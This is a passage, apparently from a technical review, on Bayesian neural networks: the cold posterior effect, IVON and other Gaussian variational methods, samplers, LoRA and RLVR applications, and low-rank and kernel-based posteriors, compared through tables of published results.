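| Set-up | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ |
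|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, with augmentation | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Per-image normalization, with augmentation | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Batch normalization, no augmentation | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Per-image normalization, no augmentation | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Cooling the posterior raises accuracy by about four points with data augmentation and lowers it by two to three without, whichever normalization the network uses. This is probably because randomly altered copies carry information beyond the original image, but the likelihood still counts each image once. Raising the likelihood to a power above one crudely corrects for this. The exact posterior therefore does not always predict badly, but this is of limited help to practitioners because the best accuracy in the table comes from using both augmentation and a cold posterior.

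*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) showed that augmentation, the prior and curation can each produce the cold posterior effect on their own. Aitchison had pointed out that benchmark datasets are curated to keep only images on which the labellers agree. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation accounts for only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that whenever cooling helps, the Bayesian posterior must have been underfitting. This description is useful but covers several possible causes, including a mean-field fit that adds too much variance on familiar inputs.

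### Seven methods at temperatures down to one ten-millionth

Earlier debate was mostly about samplers. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) studied approximations that are more practical to compute in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They used convolutional networks on handwritten digits and clothing images and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all without augmentation. Three of their seven methods were Gaussian: Bayes by Backprop, IVON, and linearized Laplace with a diagonal curvature matrix. The other four train a set of networks together while pushing their weights or predictions apart. They crossed the methods with four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and with temperatures from 1 to $10^{-7}$, except that linearized Laplace could not handle every prior.

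For a given method and dataset, the curves of accuracy against temperature were nearly the same for all the priors, but they differed greatly between methods. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, the two mean-field methods, were much more accurate at low temperatures. Linearized Laplace also improved, though less consistently, and the ensembles changed little with temperature. Even at their best temperatures, the mean-field methods had the weakest results on all three datasets, while the ensembles often matched or beat ordinary training.

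This suggests that the approximation is a separate cause of the effect. These experiments used no augmentation, so augmentation can't be responsible, and HMC without augmentation had shown no need for cooling. The excess variance that Odgers and colleagues proved for linear regression is a plausible explanation. However, these experiments had no exact posterior for comparison, and HMC had run on different networks.

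The weak temperature dependence of the other methods is less informative than it looks. When two networks are far apart, the force between them can be close to zero. Each then climbs the log posterior independently, and dividing the log posterior by $T$ changes the speed of the climb but not its end point. Such networks behave as an ordinary deep ensemble at any temperature, whether or not they resemble the posterior.

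Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tuning was also limited. They searched between 8 and 18 settings for each combination, chose the best by validation accuracy, and ran three random seeds. For IVON they tried learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* used 0.2 on CIFAR-10, where IVON at $T = 1$ outperformed ordinary training on a ResNet-18, with 94.3% accuracy against 94.0% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.175 against 0.282. The mean-field methods may therefore have ranked low as much because of their training as because of the mean-field family, and the same may be true of part of the cold posterior effect.

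### Samplers since 2021

Sampling has become much faster since then. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it should replace approximations such as the mean-field Gaussian for networks of up to tens of millions of weights. Their usual recipe is to train several networks normally and start a short chain from each. They say the sampling takes about as long as the training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. The table gives results they collected from other papers on image classifiers, with the baseline that each paper chose.

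| Network | Weights | Baseline | Log-likelihood, baseline | Log-likelihood, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged weights | −0.56 | −0.31 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the first two networks (91% against 90%, and 77% for both), so most of the gain was in the predicted probabilities. The paper also reports that sampling beat variational inference and the Laplace approximation on the ResNet-18. These are selected examples in a paper written to persuade, but they agree with the 2021 finding that samplers outperform a mean-field fit on familiar images.

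None of this supplies a better reference for judging a Gaussian approximation. The new samplers mostly skip the accept-or-reject step that makes HMC exact in the limit, and their chains stay close to where they start. Sommer and Rügamer defend skipping the step by arguing that starting points and small sample sizes cause larger errors, but they concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in networks of this size. They add that the 2021 study had the compute for only a few chains, and that later work on the same models relies far more on running many in parallel. The usual diagnostics don't settle whether chains have converged, because chains can have different weights but compute the same function, and checks on predictions can give good scores to chains that are merely alike.

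## Language models and other large networks

Language models have hundreds of millions of weights or more. No long sampling run exists at that size to compare a Gaussian posterior with, so researchers judge the fit by test scores. Much of the evidence since 2020 comes from IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), an optimizer that fits an independent Gaussian to each weight with about as much computation as ordinary training. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* introduced the current version in 2024.

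### How IVON sets a variance for every weight

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the weight by the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. IVON replaces the squared gradient with an estimate of the loss's curvature, which it also uses to set the variance of the Gaussian posterior. One step for a weight with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ goes as follows.

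1. Draw a weight $\theta = m + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian random number.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss at $\theta$ on a small batch.
3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Update the running averages $g$ of the gradient and $h$ of the curvature.
5. Move the mean by $-\alpha\,(g + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ the weight decay.
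6. Set $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}$, where $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples $N$.

Step 3 works because the gradient at the perturbed weight differs from the gradient at the mean by roughly the curvature times the perturbation. In the earlier model with one weight and one observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, the loss is $(w-2)^2/2$, and its curvature is 1 everywhere. If $m = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a draw of $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a gradient of −1.5 and a curvature estimate of −3, and a draw of $\varepsilon = -1$ gives a gradient of −2.5 and an estimate of 5. The two estimates average to 1. Once $h$ settles at 1, step 6 with $\lambda = \delta = 1$ gives $\sigma = 0.71$, the exact posterior standard deviation.

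A run of negative estimates could make $h + \delta$ negative, which would make the variance meaningless. IVON adds a small correction to the running average to prevent this. If the ordinary update would change $h + \delta$ by a fraction $u$, the corrected update multiplies $h + \delta$ by $1 + u + u^2/2$, which is never below one half.

At the optimum, each weight's precision is $\lambda$ times its average curvature plus the prior precision. In linear regression this is the diagonal of the exact precision matrix, so IVON has the same optimal independent Gaussian as Bayes by Backprop and the same errors from missing correlations. It differs in following the natural gradient, which accounts for how much a change in $m$ or $\sigma$ changes the distribution. Khan shows that when the fitted family contains the exact posterior, as with a full-covariance Gaussian in linear regression, one natural-gradient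 step with a learning rate of 1 reaches the exact posterior.

The training method affects the quality of the result. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, IVON reached 92.7% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.219, against 91.1% and 0.289 for Bayes by Backprop from the same initial posterior. Both methods maximize the ELBO over the same family, so at least one of them did not reach the best fit.

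### Costs and results in 2024

Each IVON step needs one gradient, like an Adam step, plus a random number for every weight. On the ResNet-20, IVON, AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay) and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) all took 0.38 hours and used 1.7 GB of memory. VOGN took 0.68 hours because it has to square the gradient of each example separately. The overhead was larger for language models.

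| GPT-2 size | Hours, AdamW | Hours, IVON | Memory, AdamW | Memory, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 15.0 | 18.5 | 21.8 GB | 23.2 GB |
| 355 million weights | 37.5 | 44.7 | 23.7 GB | 27.7 GB |

Training with IVON took about a fifth longer, which the 2024 paper attributes to the sampling step and unoptimized code. Prediction with the mean weights takes as much computation as with an ordinary network, but averaging predictions over 64 draws of the weights takes 64 times as much.

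The language models were trained on about 49 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, was measured on held-out text; lower is better. IVON reduced it from 18.1 to 17.9 in the smallest model, from 14.5 to 14.1 in the middle one and from 13.0 to 12.6 in the largest, which had 773 million weights. The last improvement is about 0.03 nats per token. Averaging predictions over draws from the Gaussian reduced perplexity further, but only with more than eight draws.

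On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 of 26 million weights, the 2024 paper separates the effect of the mean weights from the effect of averaging.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

The mean weights alone gave nearly all the gain in accuracy. The 2024 paper suggests this is partly because noise during training moves the mean toward regions where small changes to the weights do little harm. This benefit does not require the final Gaussian to resemble the posterior. The spread of the Gaussian mostly affected calibration, reducing calibration error by more than a third.

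The fitted variances also depend on their starting values. IVON keeps a running average of the curvature for each network weight, and all of these averages start at the same constant. In the GPT-2 runs, each new estimate had a coefficient of 1/100,000, so after 100,000 steps the starting constant still had a coefficient of about 37%. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20 reached 92.7% accuracy when the constant was 0.5 and 86.7% when it was 0.01. When it was 0.001, the initial standard deviation was 0.13 and the network never did better than guessing. An optimizer that reliably found the best Gaussian would give the same result from any of these starting values.

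### The effective sample size

The setting $\lambda$ in step 6 is called the effective sample size. If $\lambda = N$, IVON maximizes the ordinary ELBO. If $\lambda$ is larger and the weight decay $\delta$ stays fixed, the prior precision $\lambda\delta$ grows by the same factor as the weight on the data, so the target is a cold posterior with temperature $T = N/\lambda$. In the one-weight example, $\lambda = 10$ gives the cold posterior at $T = 0.1$.

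The ImageNet run used $\lambda = N = 1{,}281{,}167$, so it targeted the Bayesian posterior, under a prior variance of about 1/64 for each weight. Other successful runs targeted different distributions. The 2024 paper found that a larger $\lambda$ can stabilize fine-tuning on very small datasets, but it warns that too large a value collapses the Gaussian until it offers little benefit. In the 2026 temperature study by Cheng and colleagues, IVON was much more accurate on images at low temperatures. A good score at $\lambda = 10N$ is evidence that a narrow Gaussian around good weights predicts well, but not that the fit matched the Bayesian posterior, because it targeted a different distribution.

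### Fine-tuning with LoRA

People usually adapt a large language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction $BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) replaces AdamW with IVON in this procedure. The Gaussian then covers only the entries of $A$ and $B$, so the billions of frozen weights have no uncertainty.

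They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights, on six sets of commonsense questions. The table gives results averaged over the six sets. BLoB fits an independent Gaussian to $A$ alone with Bayes by Backprop. The Laplace methods start from the AdamW solution and predict with a linearized model. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
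|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 80.8% | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, 10 draws | 80.7% | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 80.1% | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 79.2% | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 76.4% | 19.9 | 0.69 |

IVON was the most accurate method and BLoB the best calibrated, although both use independent Gaussians. The gain in accuracy again came from the mean weights. The two Laplace rows are a cleaner test of correlations, because they start from the same trained weights and differ in their covariance. Allowing correlations more than halved the calibration error and avoided a loss of nearly three points of accuracy. In the older ImageNet results for SWAG, low-rank covariance also helped calibration most. But a diagonal covariance taken from the curvature at a peak is a worse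 choice from the diagonal family than a fitted one, as Barber and Bishop found in 1998.

The distribution evaluated for IVON was also not quite the fitted Gaussian, because Cong and colleagues set the 10% of weights with the highest variance in each matrix to zero after training. This improved calibration and kept or raised accuracy. An exact posterior gives no reason to delete the most uncertain weights, since their uncertainty is part of the distribution.

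Qwen-2.5-3B solved 66.9% of grade-school mathematics problems after fine-tuning with AdamW. After fine-tuning with IVON, it solved 68.3% using the mean weights and 68.7% using weights sampled from the Gaussian posterior. All three results used a majority vote among 32 answers per problem. The methods performed about equally on a Python coding benchmark.

### Noise as exploration in reinforcement learning

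*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, August 2026) uses IVON's Gaussian for a different purpose, exploration in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The standard method, GRPO, scores each answer against the average of its group. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

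Varied answers make such groups rarer. Raising the sampling temperature spreads probability over more words but never changes their ranking, whereas changing the weights can. The most successful variant, C3PO, draws four sets of weights from the Gaussian and uses each to generate four of the 16 answers to a problem. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained Olmo-3-1025-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. With the same number of answers, C3PO averaged 44.0% on one model, compared with 43.0% for GRPO, and 46.9% on the other, compared with 45.4%. The largest gains were on hard competition problems.

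The standard errors were about 0.5 and 0.4 points, so the first gain is within noise and the second is more convincing. These errors measure variation across repeated answers from the trained models and don't include differences between training runs. Using a single draw of the weights for each training step gave 42.7% and 46.2%, slightly worse than GRPO on one model and better on the other.

None of this depends on the Gaussian being close to a posterior. The data change as the model learns, so there is no fixed dataset for the posterior to condition on. In the main experiments the curvature began at the same constant for every weight, so the noise did too. Venkatkrishna and colleagues call $\lambda = 10^9$ common. If each of the 17,000 problems counted as one observation, this value would correspond to a temperature of about 0.00002. With a curvature of 0.001, $\lambda = 10^9$ gives each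 weight a standard deviation of 0.001, while $\lambda = 17{,}000$ would give 0.24, enough to swamp the weights of a typical language model.

### Fourteen failures in an 83-weight network

A method that works well on large networks may not work well on small ones. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (September 2026) propose a method that passes Gaussian messages through the network instead of following gradients. They compared it with IVON on one-dimensional regression, using 200 observations and a network of 83 weights. IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random datasets. On the other six, its median negative log-likelihood outside the range of the data was 2.11, while DMA's median over all 20 was 0.79.

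The test has several weaknesses. Herbrich and colleagues tried 160 combinations of settings for IVON on one dataset, of which 26 trained acceptably, and reused the best, with a learning rate of 0.6, on the 20 others. They trained on all 200 observations at once for 500 steps. With these settings, the curvature average was still about 95% of its starting value at the end, so the variances had hardly begun to adapt. When IVON was run for 2,000 steps on the tuning dataset, it scored better outside the data than the rival method, −0.40 against 0.54.

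They also describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, but the published algorithm multiplies the gradient by the perturbation. If their code follows their description, they tested a different optimizer. In the 2024 paper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.8% with squared batch gradients and 92.6% with the published estimate.

The failures still matter for checking IVON on a problem small enough for HMC. A diverged run gives no information about the best independent Gaussian, which exists for all 20 of those datasets.

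### Fewer numbers for the variances

Some researchers have argued that even the diagonal Gaussian has more variance parameters than it needs. *The k-tied Normal Distribution* (2020) reports that, in networks already trained with mean-field variational inference, a layer's matrix of posterior standard deviations can be replaced by a low-rank approximation without making predictions worse. The k-tied normal uses this low-rank structure from the start of training, setting the standard deviation of weight $W_{ij}$ to the absolute value of $\sum_{l=1}^k U_{il}V_{jl}$. With $k = 2$, a 100 × 100 layer needs 400 numbers for its variances instead of 10,000.

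Replacing the mean-field Gaussian with a k-tied Gaussian made the gradients less noisy and training faster, and predictions stayed as good. The weights remain independent, and every k-tied Gaussian is also a mean-field Gaussian, so the best k-tied Gaussian cannot be closer to the posterior in KL divergence than the best mean-field one. The equally good predictions suggest that the test scores were insensitive to much of the information in the individual variances.

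### Low-rank weights

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* writes each weight matrix as a rank-$r$ product $AB^\top$, the same structure as IVON's Gaussian in LoRA. When $r$ is small, this needs fewer parameters than a diagonal Gaussian over the full matrix. As in any product of two matrices with independent entries, two entries of $AB^\top$ can be correlated only if they share a row or a column.

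The 2026 paper tested the low-rank posterior on multilayer networks, LSTMs and transformers. The posterior was often more accurate and better calibrated than mean-field fits, and substantially better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks and predicted about as well, though the ensemble could still have the better likelihood on familiar data.

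Those gains are hard to interpret as a better approximation, because the factorization changes the model. Matrices of rank at most $r$ have zero volume in the space of all matrices, so the KL divergence from this distribution to the posterior of an ordinary network is infinite. The ELBO is finite only because it uses a prior on $A$ and $B$, and the distribution therefore approximates the posterior of a low-rank network. The paper's error bound likewise compares the low-rank network's loss with that of the best full-rank weights, and the difference is small if the full-rank matrix has only a few large singular values.

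### VIKING and the directions the data leave free

*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full weight matrix and uses a Gaussian whose covariance correlates all the weights in the network. It splits weight space at the current mean into two subspaces, the kernel and the image. The kernel contains the directions in which a small step leaves the loss on every training example unchanged, and the image contains the directions perpendicular to these. The Gaussian has one variance, $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$, in the kernel and another, $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2$, in the image.

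This family contains the exact posterior for the two-weight regression with nine observations at (1, 1). The kernel is the direction (1, −1), with variance 1, and the image is the direction (1, 1), with variance 1/19. The family also contains the exact posterior with 1,024 weights, where the mean-field fit was almost indistinguishable from the prior. But if the inputs vary in both directions with a correlation of 0.9, the data constrain every direction, so the kernel is empty and all weights share one variance. With plenty of data, the gap is then 0.83 nats, the same as for mean-field.

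A sample from the Gaussian is the mean plus $\sigma_{\text{ker}}\varepsilon_{\text{ker}} + \sigma_{\text{im}}\varepsilon_{\text{im}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{ker}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{im}}$ are the kernel and image parts of a vector $\varepsilon$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Computing $\varepsilon_{\text{ker}}$ exactly requires solving a system with one equation per training example, which is too large to solve at every training step. Projecting $\varepsilon$ onto the kernel of each batch in turn converges to $\varepsilon_{\text{ker}}$, but this takes at least one pass through the data, and the kernel changes after every training step because the mean moves.

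VIKING keeps the projected vector from the previous step, mixes in some fresh noise and projects the result onto the kernel of the current batch. Old information fades gradually as the mean moves. In a test on clothing images, leaving out the fresh noise gave the highest training accuracy but worse results on test images. Each projection takes several iterations of conjugate gradients, a standard solver for linear systems. Each iteration needs a backward pass, whereas ordinary training needs only one per step. Fadel and colleagues use one draw and a few iterations, and call the additional computation manageable.

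The table compares IVON and VIKING with a single trained network. The networks for the first four datasets are small. The network for Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, is a ResNet-34 with 21.7 million weights.

| Dataset | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, IVON | Accuracy, VIKING | Neg. log-lik., single | Neg. log-lik., IVON | Neg. log-lik., VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
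| Clothing images | 88.3% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 0.410 | 0.335 | 0.332 |
| House numbers | 94.7% | 94.3% | 96.0% | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.177 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 83.5% | 87.7% | 0.536 | 0.817 | 0.407 |
| Imagenette | 85.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 0.481 | 0.656 | 0.403 |

VIKING had the better likelihood on every dataset except the digits, by a wide margin on the last three. VIKING scored 0.898 and IVON 0.801 (0.5 is chance) at distinguishing handwritten digits from the clothing images they had trained on. I omit the calibration errors because those for the digits are several times larger than the accuracy and average confidence allow under the usual definition.

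The IVON baseline also looks weak. Its likelihood on the last three datasets was worse than a single trained network's, and on CIFAR-10 its average confidence was 76% against an accuracy of 84%, a sign of too much noise. In the 2024 paper, IVON reached 92.7% and 0.219 on CIFAR-10 with a network of similar size. A better-trained diagonal Gaussian might therefore remove much of the measured gain over this one. Also on CIFAR-10, a Laplace approximation to the last layer alone reached 89.4% and 0.406, so a Gaussian over a small part of the network did at least as well as VIKING.

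Fadel and colleagues also found that IVON's variances on CIFAR-10 were nearly the same for all weights, which they take as a sign of an inaccurate posterior. IVON's slowly updated average of the curvature could also explain this. If that average starts at a constant larger than most weights' true curvature, what remains of the constant will dominate the average, and the variances will be almost equal however much the optimal variances differ.

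Small regression problems give mixed evidence about IVON's uncertainty estimates. The 2024 paper shows an IVON fit whose error bars widen in a gap between data points. Fadel and colleagues found that IVON fitted ten points from a sine curve well but gave uninformative uncertainty, while VIKING's error bars widened near the edge of the data and beyond it. Odgers and colleagues found that IVON's uncertainty bands around the data were much wider with 512 units per layer than with 16.

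VIKING's kernel also includes directions that change the network's predictions. VIKING uses only one gradient per training example, that of the loss, so the kernel can include a step that changes the predicted distribution for an image by moving probability from one wrong class to another, because the loss on that image stays the same.

### Test scores without a reference

For large networks, test scores are nearly the only evidence of how closely a Gaussian posterior approximates the true one, and a small problem with an HMC reference shows how misleading they can be. Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, trained a small convolutional network to sort radio galaxies into two types. They compared IVON with Bayes by Backprop and HMC, and tried effective sample sizes from $0.1N$ to $100N$, of which $10N$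 worked best.

| Method | Test error | Uncertainty calibration error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.16% | 14.8 | 7 days |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.94% | 12.8 | 40 minutes |
| IVON, $\lambda = 10N$ | 3.07% | 8.4 | 25 minutes |
| IVON, $\lambda = 100N$ | 3.36% | 12.2 | 25 minutes |

HMC has the highest calibration error even though it approximates the posterior most closely, so calibration does not measure closeness to the posterior. The differences in test error are small compared with the spread between runs. IVON performed best with a target colder than the Bayesian posterior, so part of its advantage in calibration may come from not matching that posterior.

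The methods ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar data. All three recognized optical galaxies as unlike the training images. For radio galaxies from another telescope, HMC was the most reliable, followed by Bayes by Backprop, while IVON could not detect the change dependably. On corrupted photographs, however, Izmailov and colleagues had found HMC less accurate than a mean-field Gaussian. A method that scores well on unfamiliar data can therefore approximate the posterior well on one task and poorly on another, so judging the approximation requires comparing it with the reference posterior.

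Accuracy is the least informative of the three. The mean weights alone gave most of IVON's gain on ImageNet and in fine-tuning, and a single setting of the weights has no spread to compare with the posterior's. Calibration depends on the spread, but a temperature can adjust it without bringing the shape of the Gaussian closer to the posterior.

For a fixed network, prior and dataset, the Gaussian with the higher ELBO at $\lambda = N$ has the smaller KL divergence from the posterior, so two fits can be compared without a reference posterior. IVON and VIKING could both be scored this way, since the KL term between two Gaussians has a formula and draws from $q$ can estimate the rest. The scores would rank the two fits but wouldn't show how far either is from the posterior. The ranking would also be in weight space, where the better fit can still give worse error bars, as happened when Foong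 and colleagues trained on the ELBO from an initialization that already had the right uncertainty.
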